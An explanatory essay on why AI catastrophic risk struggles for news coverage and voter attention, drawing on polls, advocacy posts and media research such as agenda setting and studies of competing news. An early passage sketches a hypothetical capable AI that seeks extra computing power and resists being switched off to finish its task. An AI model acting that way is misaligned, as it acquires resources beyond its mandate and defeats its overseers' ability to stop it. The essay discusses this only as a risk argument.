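# Public attention to AI risk: competition with other news, and ways of raising awareness

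## What does it mean to say that AI risk gets lost in the news?

AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction, because people lose control of them or misuse them. The term excludes much of what people dislike about AI, such as discrimination, fraud, surveillance and job loss, which current systems already cause and which have identifiable victims. AI risk mostly concerns systems more capable than today's, and informed people disagree about how real it is. Noah Wilson's 2025 Effective Altruism Forum post on public outreach cites a survey of 2,700 AI researchers in which most put the chance of extinction or a comparable catastrophe at 5% or more. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a July 2026 post, the head of the French think tank CeSIA, who is worried about AI risk, says that the AI researcher Yann LeCun and many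 economists are not.

People who worry about AI risk often call it technical, and an example from Wilson's post shows why. Suppose someone tells a very capable future system to design a nuclear power plant. More computing power would help with this hard job, so the system might try to persuade someone to supply it. It would also have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it couldn't design the plant while off. Neither behavior requires malice or a wish to live, because more resources and continued operation are useful for almost any goal. The argument therefore applies even to systems with ordinary jobs.

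Developers train chatbots on data and understand only part of how the resulting systems work. Ruthenis (2025), in *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, supposes that most people think programmers wrote chatbots by hand and can see how they work. In his view, it takes a lot of expertise to understand how a chatbot could lead to a catastrophe. A news report has only a few hundred words to explain it.

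The other common description, "slow-moving", fits the appearance of visible harm better than it fits the technology. Wilson's reading material for the public compares AI to climate change, a series of small harms that gradually wear down institutions and people's control over their own lives. Yet most of those who use the comparison think the technology is moving very fast; the head of CeSIA thinks a catastrophe may be only a few years off. The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* (2025), describes a different danger, one that shows no early signs because AI "could go well up until it goes really badly". Both are difficult for a news editor to cover because neither supplies anything to report today.

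### Awareness, concern and salience

Suppose a family with an old boiler knows that old boilers can leak carbon monoxide. This is awareness. If asked whether the risk worries them, they say yes, which is concern. But if asked what is on their minds this month, with no mention of boilers, they talk about the rent and their daughter's exams. The boiler has low salience, meaning a low place among their priorities, so they don't call an engineer.

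Pollsters measure salience by asking people to name a problem without suggesting any. Gallup (2026) asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In September 2026, 31% named an economic problem, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. In 2025, Gallup also asked people in 107 countries about their country's biggest problem. The economy came first worldwide, but politics came first in the United States, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). According to the CeSIA post, about 1% of respondents in Gallup's American series name AI.

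People answer very differently when a question names AI. The same post cites a June 2025 YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were concerned that AI might drive humanity extinct. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a poll in which 89% of Britons wanted an independent AI regulator with real powers of enforcement. It also cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant slower development.

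Both kinds of figure have limits. Gallup asks for the most important problem, so its results can miss a person who ranks AI fourth, and someone who fears that AI will take her job may answer "jobs". Concern can also be weak, as some people seem to believe that AI could well cause extinction without worrying much about it. Wilson cites a 2023 survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities in which 22% of American adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within fifty years, while 72% worried about AI risks little or not at all.

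### The argument, step by step

The claim that AI risk gets lost in the news is really a chain of claims:

1. Attention is limited. News organisations and their audiences can follow only a few issues at a time.
2. News favours events, things that happened on a particular day to particular people.
3. AI risk offers few events that an outsider would recognise as signs of it.
4. AI risk therefore loses coverage to other stories.
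5. Issues with little coverage stay low among voters' priorities, and politicians respond to what voters put first.
6. Politicians therefore feel no pressure to act on AI risk.

Wilson writes that AI risk seemed to him to have won a place in public debate after the release of ChatGPT, and again with the 2023 open letter on extinction, but that it has since "mostly dropped out of major media conversations". He gives no count of articles, so this is the impression of someone who follows the subject closely, and a count could show that it is wrong.

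Recent events have cast the most doubt on the third step. The head of CeSIA still wrote in July 2026 that "Nothing legible has happened yet", but the same post mentions a hacker who used Claude, Anthropic's AI system, to break into the Mexican government's systems. That was clearly an event, though people who heard of it could see it as computer crime. Ministerial staff reacted in much the same way when he told them about Anthropic's newer model Mythos. They took an interest in cybersecurity but nothing beyond it, and asked him whether it wasn't just hype. So the premise no longer holds if it means that nothing happens. It may hold if it means that what happens doesn't look like a sign of catastrophe to people without the background, but this is harder to check, because any ignored incident can be called illegible afterwards.

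Leicht's essay argues for the last two steps. He writes that safety regulation does well when pollsters ask about it, but is "nowhere to be seen" when people rank the issues they care about, so a politician gains little by taking it up. A self-described outsider to the field replied more bluntly on the forum LessWrong in *AI safety policy won't go on like this* (2025), also titled "AI Safety Advocacy Is Failing Because Nobody Cares". The post argues that politicians only ever react, and that advocacy for something is "just noise" to them until voters want it.

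That reply often appears alongside Wilson's post as if it made the same complaint, but the two differ. According to the reply, the average voter has already seen AI risk in the news, as he has climate change, thinks that somebody should do something, and gets on with his day. If this is right, the fifth step fails, because coverage doesn't change priorities. Ruthenis instead thinks that the public is largely uninformed, reacts sensibly once someone explains the matter, and would put real pressure on the US government if it knew. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, also treats lack of information as the problem. He describes the campaign group ControlAI, which first gets people's attention and then informs them. Of the more than 150 British lawmakers it briefed, 112 went on to support its campaign. Those lawmakers had agreed to a briefing and are not the public,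 so the figure cannot settle which view of the ordinary voter is correct, but it counts against the idea that politicians never act before voters do.

Leicht recalls that in 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, set up the UK's AI Safety Institute and called an international summit after repeated meetings with prominent safety advocates, though hardly any voters had asked him to. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* describes both this approach, arguing with decision-makers directly, and raising public concern in the hope that it will put pressure on them. Both approaches assume that important groups would care more about AI safety if they were better informed, which the article calls a reasonable assumption with limits. Leicht would answer that the direct approach no longer works, because politicians then knew that they knew nothing about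 AI and welcomed experts, whereas now they think they understand it. The sixth step is easier to defend as a claim about the present than as a general rule about politics.

A rival explanation is that AI risk got little attention because the people who believed in it seldom addressed the public, not because other news was unusually prominent. Leicht describes the safety movement as an elite movement by design, with little to offer a general audience. The CeSIA post estimates that American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. It also describes a joint submission to an international consultation by roughly ten civil-society organisations, most of which had signed a call for limits on dangerous AI. The submission named no specific risk because the organisations feared that officials would stop reading. The post is by the head of an advocacy organisation, who says readers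 should discount for that, but the account of the submission does not depend on his estimates. If this explanation is the main one, AI risk would get little more attention even in a week with less other news.

Some critics think instead that AI risk has had too much attention. The essay *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* comes close to this view, arguing that spreading belief in superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) backfired by inspiring the founders of the companies now trying to build it.

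### Four things "noise" can mean

Advocates who complain that AI risk gets lost in the news may mean any of four things, and evidence for one can be evidence against another.

The simplest competitor is unrelated news, such as a war or an election. Crowding out, in the strict sense, means that attention to one issue reduces attention to another. If this happens to AI risk, coverage of it should dip when something large and unconnected happens and recover when the news is quiet. Earthquakes make a better test than elections because nobody can time an announcement around an earthquake, and research on competing news stories relies on unpredictable events of this kind. If coverage of AI risk is just as scarce in slow weeks in August, unrelated news is not what keeps it out. Gallup's figures are weak evidence for crowding out. More Americans name an economic problem (31%) than name AI, but the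 figures don't show whether more would name AI if the economy improved.

Wilson means that AI risk gets lost among other news about AI. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Wilson complains that reporters covered this as a leadership battle, when they could have treated it as a story about who governs a dangerous technology. He adds two stories from early 2025 that didn't prompt much coverage of safety either: the cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the American data-centre project Stargate.

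To confirm this version, one would need to find fewer stories about AI risk as stories about products, share prices and executives multiply. A fall in risk's share of AI coverage would not be enough. If coverage of AI grows fivefold and coverage of AI risk only doubles, that share drops by more than half, yet readers meet the subject twice as often as before. The version would be refuted if the two kinds of story rose and fell together, with the corporate stories mentioning risk to readers who would otherwise have seen nothing about it. Even the OpenAI affair could be such a case, and Wilson does not compare the coverage it produced with coverage from the month before.

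Noise can also mean competing accounts of what is dangerous about AI. CeSIA searched the 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance and found "cyber" in 518, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. A commenter objected that searching for exact words misses a great deal, had an AI model read every submission, and found 108 (7%) that raised loss of control or something close to it. The head of CeSIA then rechecked, with an AI model's help, the submissions his own tool had marked as being about AI pursuing its own goals, and found about nine that discussed this in terms of extinction or human disempowerment. These counts can all be right because the first covers exact words, the second a broad theme, and the third a narrower set of outcomes.

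None of them shows displacement, however. An organisation that wrote about cyberattacks might otherwise have written about AI takeover, or it might have written nothing. Decisive evidence would be that people who read about bias or job loss become less worried about catastrophe, or that editors and officials swap one subject for the other. If worry about one tends to raise worry about the other, the two subjects support each other more than they compete. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* leans towards this view. It cites an NBC News poll in which American voters' net opinion of AI was worse than their opinion of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, and argues that the safety community has underestimated how widespread frustration with AI is.

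The last candidate is fatigue, in which people have heard so many earlier warnings that they no longer listen. If this is happening, the same message from an equally credible person should get less coverage and move people less the fifth time than the first. Suspicion of hype is easily mistaken for fatigue. The officials who asked about hype after Mythos distrusted Anthropic, and a person can distrust a company the first time they hear its warning. A commenter on Ruthenis's post describes something similar among office workers, whose managers have promised so much of AI that anyone who says it is improving quickly now sounds like the boss. Those workers are tired of sales talk rather than warnings, but they may well be less receptive to a warning about powerful AI as a result.

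Fatigue also matters because, if it is the real problem, repeating the warning makes it worse. But the head of CeSIA believes that a single conversation achieves almost nothing and that officials need to hear the same warning repeatedly from independent people, so he wants funders to stop treating repetition as waste. The only observation on this from a practitioner is an anecdote, but it supports him. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that has placed articles about AI risk in the press since 2021, recalls in a comment on Ruthenis's post that journalists reported it as news even when Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, moved his estimate of the chance of doom from 10% to a range of 10 to 20%.

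## How does one news story push out another?

An editor with a full bulletin can add a story only by dropping another. In the early 1990s the evening news on an American television network ran for about 22 minutes excluding advertisements, enough for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the *New York Times* usually carried seven or eight. The communication researcher Zhu (1992), who gives these figures in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, thought that newer outlets such as CNN had not removed the limit. Round-the-clock news provided far more material, but he saw little evidence that it covered more issues, and viewers still had only 24 hours in a day. The same probably applies to a news website, which can have any number of pages but only one home page.

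The sociologists Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) had already based a theory of public problems on this kind of limit. In their theory, public attention is scarce, and problems and the people who promote them compete for it in "public arenas" such as the news media. Each arena has a limited "carrying capacity" for problems. *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, a later article about blogs, gives newspaper column space and television airtime as examples. A problem must stay dramatic to remain in an arena. The arenas are linked, so attention in one can bring attention in another.

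According to Geels and Penna's (2015) summary, Hilgartner and Bosk expect this competition to make a few problems famous. Professionals and activists sustain attention to a larger number, and most problems never get more than marginal public discussion. In these terms, Wilson's complaint is that AI risk came close to being famous in 2023 and now depends on its activists again.

### An invented bulletin

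Suppose a nightly news bulletin has 12 slots, and its editor divides them among issues by the strength of their claims to airtime. The table shows each claim as a weight, and all the numbers are invented. One night there is a large earthquake.

| Issue | Weight | Slots on an ordinary night | Exact share after the earthquake | Slots after the earthquake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 3 |
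| Election | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| War abroad | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Hospitals | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| AI risk | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Earthquake | 24 | none | 6 | 6 |

On an ordinary night the weights add up to 24, and an issue gets one slot for every two points. The earthquake doubles the total to 48, so each slot now requires four points. AI risk still has two points, which is now only enough for half a slot. Slots can't be split, so the editor rounds in favour of the bigger issues. The economy drops from five slots to three, and AI risk drops from one to none.

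If an event of this size happened once a month and dominated the bulletin for a week, AI risk would lose 84 of its 364 stories a year, or 23%. Even without such events, the issue has only one slot in twelve because its weight is low. Doubling that weight would gain it far more airtime than a year without earthquakes would.

The example also assumes that the earthquake doesn't increase coverage of any other topic. In practice, reporters would follow the injured to the hospitals, and the hospitals might get more coverage than before.

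### Disasters during the Olympics

In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day a student shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta, a month after the Columbine massacre. The American networks covered the shooting at length but did not cover the storm, and the storm's victims received no relief from the US government. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, a storm of similar size had killed 250 people in India. The networks covered that storm, the US ambassador declared it a disaster two days later, and its victims received aid.

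Two storms can't prove a pattern. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) looked for the same pattern in 5,212 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. The networks covered roughly one in ten of them, and the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to about one in five.

Eisensee and Strömberg needed something that changed how much coverage a disaster got but was otherwise unrelated to how badly its victims needed help. Comparing disasters that made the news with those that didn't would not show whether coverage led to aid, because a terrible disaster would attract both even if officials never watched television. Officials might also tip off reporters about disasters they already planned to help with.

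The Olympic Games met this requirement. Organisers fix the dates years in advance, and the Games do not affect how severe a disaster is. Disasters during the Games should therefore be much like other disasters, except that they compete with an average of 3.6 Olympic stories a day on the network news. If their victims receive less relief, the most likely reason is the lost coverage. The Games therefore provide a natural experiment, similar to one in which a researcher assigns disasters to busy or quiet news weeks at random.

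Storms, floods and the Games are all seasonal, so the economists adjusted for month and year, as well as for country and type of disaster. They confirmed that disasters during the Games had not killed or affected significantly more or fewer people than disasters at other times.

Their second measure, news pressure, covers busy periods of every kind. It is the number of minutes a typical broadcast gives to its first three items, averaged over the 40 days after a disaster. On 3 October 1995, when a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder, broadcasts gave an average of sixteen and a half minutes to their first three items, which were all about him, and NBC reported nothing else that night.

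During the Olympics, a disaster was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and about 6 points less likely to receive relief. When the first three news items ran 2.4 minutes longer than usual, a disaster was 4 points less likely to be covered and 3 points less likely to receive relief. These effects are large, given that only one disaster in ten gets any coverage.

Eisensee and Strömberg also expressed the effects in deaths. To have the same chance of relief, a disaster during the Olympics must kill three times as many people as one on an ordinary day. A disaster at the time of highest news pressure must kill about six times as many as one at the time of lowest pressure. The second ratio follows from two of their estimates. Each extra minute of news pressure lowers the chance of relief by 0.78 points, and the extremes in their data were 4.42 and 14.19 minutes, so the busiest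 period costs a disaster about 7.6 points. Multiplying the number of deaths by 2.72 (the mathematical constant *e*) raises the chance by 4.42 points. Making up the difference therefore takes

deaths ratio = exp(0.0078 × (14.19 − 4.42) / 0.0442) ≈ 5.6.

Eisensee and Strömberg also checked whether big stories might affect relief by distracting officials directly, rather than through television coverage. When they removed the four summer Games that had caused political trouble (1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984), the link between the Olympics and relief was just as strong. They also left out the busiest third of each year for news, reasoning that among the remaining days, a quieter news day wouldn't in itself make officials more willing to declare a disaster. Their estimate of the effect of coverage on relief hardly changed, though with less data some of the results behind it were no longer statistically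 significant.

News coverage made little difference to whether most disasters received relief. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami would have received it without coverage, and many small landslides would not have received it even with coverage. On average, coverage raises the chance of relief by no more than about 16 percentage points. For disasters that make the news only when little else is happening, the estimate is around 70 points, though it is imprecise (standard error 25). Competing news therefore matters most for borderline stories. Stories about an issue like AI risk are likely to be borderline, because some editors consider it important and others consider it speculative.

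The type of disaster affected coverage much more than its timing did. Networks covered about 30% of earthquakes and volcanic eruptions but under 5% of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. For every person killed by a volcano, 38,920 people had to die in a food shortage for the two disasters to have the same chance of coverage. Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similar pattern in 135 million articles from 123 countries, with earthquakes, accidents and wildfires well ahead of floods, droughts and extreme heat or cold. In the invented bulletin, these would be differences in weight, and an issue with a low weight is at a disadvantage every night of the year.

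Eisensee and Strömberg also looked for fatigue and found the opposite. A disaster was about 7 percentage points more likely to make the news if the networks had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. Editors seem to treat the second disaster as part of a story that viewers are already following. But the finding covers only three days, so it is weak evidence about how fatigue affects coverage of warnings repeated over many years.

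The study covers half-hour television programmes, foreign disasters and a kind of decision that an ambassador can make in two days. Laws on AI take much longer, and a legislature that misses the news one week can return to the subject the next. Still, the study is some of the best evidence that one story can push out an unrelated one, and that the lost coverage can change what a government does.

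### How long a story lasts

Even the disasters that reached the network news rarely stayed there. In 85% of cases the networks covered them on a single day.

People who want more press coverage of AI risk often repeat the figure that even the biggest stories last a median of seven days. It appears to come from *The Lifespan of News Stories*, a project by the design studio Schema with Google Trends and Axios. The project tracked how often people searched Google for a story, so it measured public interest rather than press coverage. People stop searching once they know what happened, while newspapers may cover a resulting trial or inquiry for months. The figure is a reasonable guide to how long the public will look for more about a story, but it doesn't show that editors drop the subject after a week.

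Online attention seems to have sped up. *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, a 2019 paper by Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, found that the average time a hashtag stayed among the fifty most used on Twitter fell from 17.5 hours in 2013 to 11.9 hours in 2016. Hashtags peaked at about the same level of use as before, but rose and fell faster. The researchers saw a similar acceleration in cinema ticket sales and Google searches, among other things, but not in Wikipedia or scientific papers. Their explanation is that when more material competes for attention, people use up each topic sooner and move to the next. A political issue can still stay in the news for years through a series of new hashtags, even if each one fades within a day.

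*Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes what happens to whole issues over those longer periods. Downs, an American economist, thought the public's sense of crisis mostly reflects a cycle of rising interest and then boredom, and has little to do with whether the problem itself is getting worse. He was writing when enthusiasm for the environment was great, and he wondered how long it would last.

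His cycle begins with a "pre-problem" stage, in which things are bad and some experts are alarmed but most people haven't noticed. Conditions are usually worse at this point than when the public takes an interest. Then a dramatic event, such as the American riots of 1965 to 1967, alarms the public and makes people confident that the country can fix the problem quickly. In the third stage people realize that a solution would cost a great deal of money and take something away from those who benefit from the way things are, as car owners benefit from the traffic that causes smog. Interest then declines as some people lose heart, some avoid the subject because they find it threatening, and others get bored. Meanwhile another issue is usually entering its own stage of alarm. In the last stage the old problem gets little attention, with occasional revivals of interest.

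Downs points out that when an issue falls into limbo, the agencies and programmes created in the excited phase tend to survive, as the Office of Economic Opportunity outlived the "War on Poverty" that produced it. Problems that have been through the cycle also get more attention on average than those the public has never discovered. Peters and Hogwood (1985) later found that government's organisational activity in a policy area peaks when public concern is highest or immediately afterwards, which makes a short burst of attention more valuable than its length suggests.

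Downs expected only some problems to behave like this. Typically, they hurt a minority, come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are not intrinsically exciting or have stopped being exciting. AI risk fits the second condition well but the first badly, since a catastrophe would affect everyone. For now, though, it has no victims, so nobody is reminded of it by daily experience.

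Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991) argue in *AIDS in the 1980s* that boredom and competition work together to make an issue fade. The stages describe the rise and fall, and competition with other issues moves an issue from one stage to the next or leaves it stuck. This makes it difficult to tell from a falling line on a graph whether people grew tired of a subject or something else came up. Eisensee and Strömberg's method can separate the two because it uses disasters that have only just happened, which people have not had time to tire of.

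### From the bulletin to people's priorities

The number of stories about an issue matters more to advocates if it affects how important voters think the issue is. Research on this effect, called agenda setting, began with *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), by McCombs and Shaw. During the 1968 presidential campaign, they interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided on a candidate. They asked each voter which two or three things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over the same weeks, they collected stories from the nine newspapers, magazines and news programmes that supplied almost all the town's political news. They then sorted the stories and the voters' answers into the same categories.

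The media's priorities matched voters' almost perfectly. The correlation between the space major stories gave the main issues and the importance voters attached to them was +.967, where 1 would be an exact match. For minor stories it was +.979. Voters' priorities also tended to follow the news as a whole more closely than the news about the candidate they leaned towards, so they were evidently taking in stories they hadn't looked for.

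McCombs and Shaw acknowledge that their correlations don't prove an effect. Editors and voters might both be reacting to the Vietnam War, or editors might be printing what readers already wanted. They reply that few voters see national politics except through the media, and that other studies had found journalists and readers to have quite different tastes in news. These are fair points, but they only make an effect more plausible, and the correlations rest on about five issues in one university town. McCombs reported in a later review that most such comparisons give a correlation of at least +.50. For the 1960s as a whole, the correlation between coverage in news magazines and answers to Gallup's question about the most important problem was +.78. With so many correlations, coincidence is very unlikely, but they don't show whether the media influence the public or the reverse.

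McCombs and Shaw measured salience, meaning how important people consider an issue, rather than opinion. They quote the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who thought the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

A list of priorities can't have everything at the top, so a rise for one issue means a fall for another. Zhu turned this into what he called a zero-sum theory and wrote it as an equation:

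ΔP = b · Σ(M × Qᵢ) − c · Σ(Nᵢ × P)

Here P is the share of the public that names a given issue as the most important problem, and ΔP is the weekly change in that share. M is the previous week's coverage of the issue. Qᵢ is the share of people who named a rival issue *i*, and Nᵢ is the coverage of that rival. The constants b and c measure how strongly people respond. The first half of the equation represents people who switch to the issue from its rivals because of news about it, and the second half represents those who switch back because of news about the rivals.

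In Zhu's model, an issue's losses depend on P, the share of people it already has, which for AI is only about 1%. A surge of news about the economy can therefore take very few people away from AI. The main harm would come through M. If the surge also reduced coverage of AI, fewer new people would join.

Zhu tested the model on 48 weeks in 1990 and 1991, when the three problems Americans named most often were the federal budget deficit, the Gulf War and the recession. He compared 16 national polls with stories on the front page of the *New York Times* and on three networks' evening news. His predictions held for the war and the deficit. News about the war drew people's attention away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait and again as American troops gathered, and news about the deficit drew attention away from the war when the federal government shut down in October 1990.

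Contrary to the prediction, news about the war and the deficit made people more likely to name the recession, probably because reporters kept speculating about the damage to the economy. The recession gained from its rivals' publicity, as the hospitals did after the earthquake. Zhu counts four of the six relationships he tested as competitive, but only two of those four were statistically significant. The two that went the other way were also significant, so "zero-sum" is too strong a name for the result. The three issues also made up only 40% of people's answers, so some of the movement may have been to and from problems he didn't count.

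Polls that accept only one answer also force issues to compete. Zhu replies that people name four or five problems at most, even when interviewers let them name as many as they like. This supports a limit on how many problems come to mind, but it doesn't show that people have stopped caring about the ones they don't name.

### Does worry run out as well?

Writing about climate change in 2006, the psychologist Elke Weber used the phrase "finite pool of worry" for the idea that people can worry only so much, so when they worry more about one danger they worry less about others. If she is right, a war or a recession both takes AI risk off the front page and makes people less afraid of it.

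Concern about climate change fell in the United States and Europe in the years after the 2008 financial crisis, which seemed to support her. In 2012 the political scientists Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal argued that the recession was the main reason. But a recession could change people's opinions about climate change without using up their supply of worry. Someone who has just lost his job may decide that the country can't afford to cut emissions, and then find it comfortable to believe that the problem was exaggerated.

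The COVID-19 pandemic was a better test, since it was sudden and frightening and had little to do with the climate. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents about climate change in April 2019 and June 2020, and found little sign that concern had fallen. In the second survey, three months after the first lockdown began, respondents rated climate change as a bigger threat than COVID-19. In the United States, about two-thirds of Americans said in April 2020 that they were at least somewhat worried about global warming, close to the highest level recorded in the regular survey run by Yale and George Mason universities.

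In a 2023 paper, Matthew Sisco and colleagues tested attention and worry separately. As COVID-19 took up more attention, climate change received less, but people who worried more about the virus tended, if anything, to worry more about the climate as well. One fear may make a person more alert to others, or some people may worry more in general, and neither explanation fits the idea that people have a fixed supply of worry.

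The best evidence on the other side comes from Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh, who studied Twitter from 2019 to 2021. On days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths, people posted fewer tweets about climate change, and those tweets contained less fear and anger. Smirnov and Hsieh take this as support for the finite pool of worry. A limit on attention would explain the fall in the number of tweets just as well. It is harder to explain the calmer language that way, but the people who tweet about the climate in the worst week of a pandemic may differ from those who do so in an ordinary week. Committed campaigners and scientists could make up more of the total, which would make the average tweet calmer even if no one had become calmer. Evensen's team avoided this problem by questioning the same people twice.

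The limit on news space is well supported, including by a natural experiment. A limit on how many problems people will name at once is plausible, but a limit on worry is doubtful. A large unrelated story can probably take AI risk out of the news for a while without making the people who already fear it much less fearful. The pandemic studies don't guarantee this, because climate change had been in the news for more than thirty years by 2020 and many people's views on it were already fixed. Worry about AI is newer and may be easier to displace.

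## Why does a slow, technical risk struggle for news coverage?

In the invented bulletin, AI risk lost its only slot because its weight was low every night of the year. Journalism researchers call the qualities that give a story its weight *news values*. The best-known list, in *The Structure of Foreign News* (Galtung and Ruge, 1965), has twelve. The first concerns how long an event takes to unfold. A murder happens between one issue of a daily paper and the next, so the paper can tell the whole story in the morning, but a dam takes years to build, and the paper doesn't cover it until the inauguration. Galtung and Ruge concluded that slow developments go unreported unless they reach a dramatic climax.

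They reached this conclusion by reasoning, and admitted that they had no observations of journalists choosing stories. Eisensee and Strömberg's figures provide some of the missing evidence because they include disasters that the networks ignored. The networks covered slow droughts much less often than sudden earthquakes. But earthquakes also make better television, so speed may not be the whole explanation.

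### How AI risk scores

Harcup and O'Neill's *What is news?* (2016) examined the news values in 711 of the main stories in ten British newspapers from November 2014. It found bad news in 62% of the stories, surprise in 49% and entertainment in 47%. Only 23% had magnitude, which covers large potential effects as well as large numbers of people. Magnitude is AI risk's greatest strength as a story, so the low figure is discouraging. It isn't conclusive, because the study covered only stories that editors had accepted. If magnitude was even rarer among the stories they rejected, it may still improve a story's chances.

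Harcup and O'Neill's revised list of fifteen news values has separate entries for conflict, drama and striking pictures or sound. AI risk fits several of the fifteen because it is bad news, it involves very powerful companies, and well-known people argue about it in public.

A slow, technical risk produces few recent events for journalists to report. Advocates mostly have forecasts to offer, and a forecast is no more urgent one day than the next. They can create an event, for example by publishing an open letter, but they need a new idea each time.

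AI risk also has no victims yet, only people who warn about it and people who build the systems. Galtung and Ruge thought that journalists prefer events they can trace to particular people. One interview is enough for a story about a person, while a story about a social structure, such as competition between AI companies, takes many interviews and a lot of data. A reporter with little time is therefore more likely to write about Sam Altman than about that competition.

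AI risk is also hard to illustrate fairly. In *Climate communication for biologists*, Lewandowsky and Whitmarsh (2018) distinguish fair pictures of climate change from misleading ones. Photographs of a retreating glacier are fair because they show a long-term trend that holds for most of the world's glaciers. The snowball that Senator James Inhofe brought into the US Senate in February 2015 was misleading because one cold day is not evidence of the long-term trend. A picture of a menacing robot would mislead in a similar way, because the argument about the nuclear power plant doesn't depend on robots or menace. A graph of what AI systems can do would be fairer, but readers would have to work out the danger for themselves.

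Conflict helps stories about AI more than it helps stories about AI risk. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the news had conflict, surprise, powerful people and an unfolding drama, so it could fill a front page without mentioning catastrophe. Editors could have covered it the way Wilson complains they did without deciding that AI risk was unimportant. Galtung and Ruge expected journalists to prefer events with one clear meaning, so conflict among experts may even make AI risk less likely to be covered.

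They also thought that editors want a varied bulletin, so a story is harder to get in when there are already several of its kind, such as foreign news. If editors think of AI as one kind of news, a warning about AI competes more directly with an AI product launch than with an earthquake.

A trend can become a story without any new event. Harcup and O'Neill studied 25 of the British news stories shared most on social media in 2014, including a *Telegraph* graphic of the Palestinian children killed by Israeli forces over time. But each mark on that graphic represented a death, and AI risk has nothing comparable to count.

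### Getting used to a trend

Even a trend that people can feel may stop seeming worth mentioning. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how quickly this happens with the weather. They collected 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted those about the weather in each county and week. Because temperatures had changed more in some places and seasons than in others since the 1980s, they could check whether people who had already had several unusual years tweeted less about the next one.

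People tweeted less about unusual temperatures when they recurred year after year. Unusual cold prompted extra tweets at first, but people stopped remarking on it after more than five unusually cold years in a row. They seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the period two to four years earlier. Unusual heat became unremarkable even faster, though that estimate is less precise.

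To test whether people had stopped mentioning the temperature because they no longer minded it, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made these tweets gloomier after five to ten years, so people had stopped talking about the weather even though it still bothered them.

A steady trend can go unnoticed, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose the climate warms by *r* degrees a year and people compare today with the average of the period from two to eight years ago, giving each year equal weight. The midpoint of that period is five years ago, so the difference is always 5*r*. At an invented rate of 0.05 degrees a year, this is 0.25 degrees, which is easily lost among the ordinary differences between years. After fifty years the climate has warmed by 2.5 degrees, but the difference from people's baseline is still only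 0.25 degrees. Moore and colleagues applied their own estimates to climate projections with high emissions and found that, on average, 26% of the years in this century would seem cooler than normal.

The same calculation gives a different result for AI, because *r* is much larger. Someone whose idea of a normal computer dated from two to eight years ago would find today's chatbots astonishing. If people take progress in AI for granted, they must be adjusting to it much faster than to the weather. This may well be true, since people experience early March weather once a year but can use a chatbot every day. The weather study doesn't show it, though, and people can find chatbots ordinary and still fear what comes next.

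### A lake that freezes or doesn't

In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues looked for a way to make a gradual trend more noticeable. They told 799 people about a fictional town with cold winters, where residents skated on the lake. Each person then saw one of two kinds of graph, chosen at random. One showed the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the other showed only whether the lake had frozen completely each winter. The researchers made the graphs in pairs with equally strong trends.

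On a scale of 1 to 10, people who saw the temperatures rated the impact of climate change on the town at 6.6 on average, and people who saw the lake record rated it at 7.5. The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), gives the difference as 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54), a modest effect. People who saw the lake record also thought the temperature had risen more, although they had seen no temperatures. The main result held in a replication with 440 people, in a version that added a trend line to the temperature graph, and in an experiment with real-world data.

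Liu and colleagues think the lake record creates an illusion of sudden change. In a further experiment with 398 people, 73% of those who saw a lake record thought the pattern had changed at a particular point, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. Neither set of data contained such a point. People who believed they had seen one rated the impact of climate change higher. A statistical model that searched for the most likely break point also tended to detect a sudden change where there was none.

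The two graphs differ in content as well as form. In *Informing the Boiling Frog*, an article about the research, the team accepts that emotional connection and reduced mental effort could also contribute to the effect. Participants had just read about the skating, so the lake record showed them something the town was losing. A cleaner test of the yes-or-no form would show both groups temperatures, with exact figures for one group and only "above average" or "below average" for the other.

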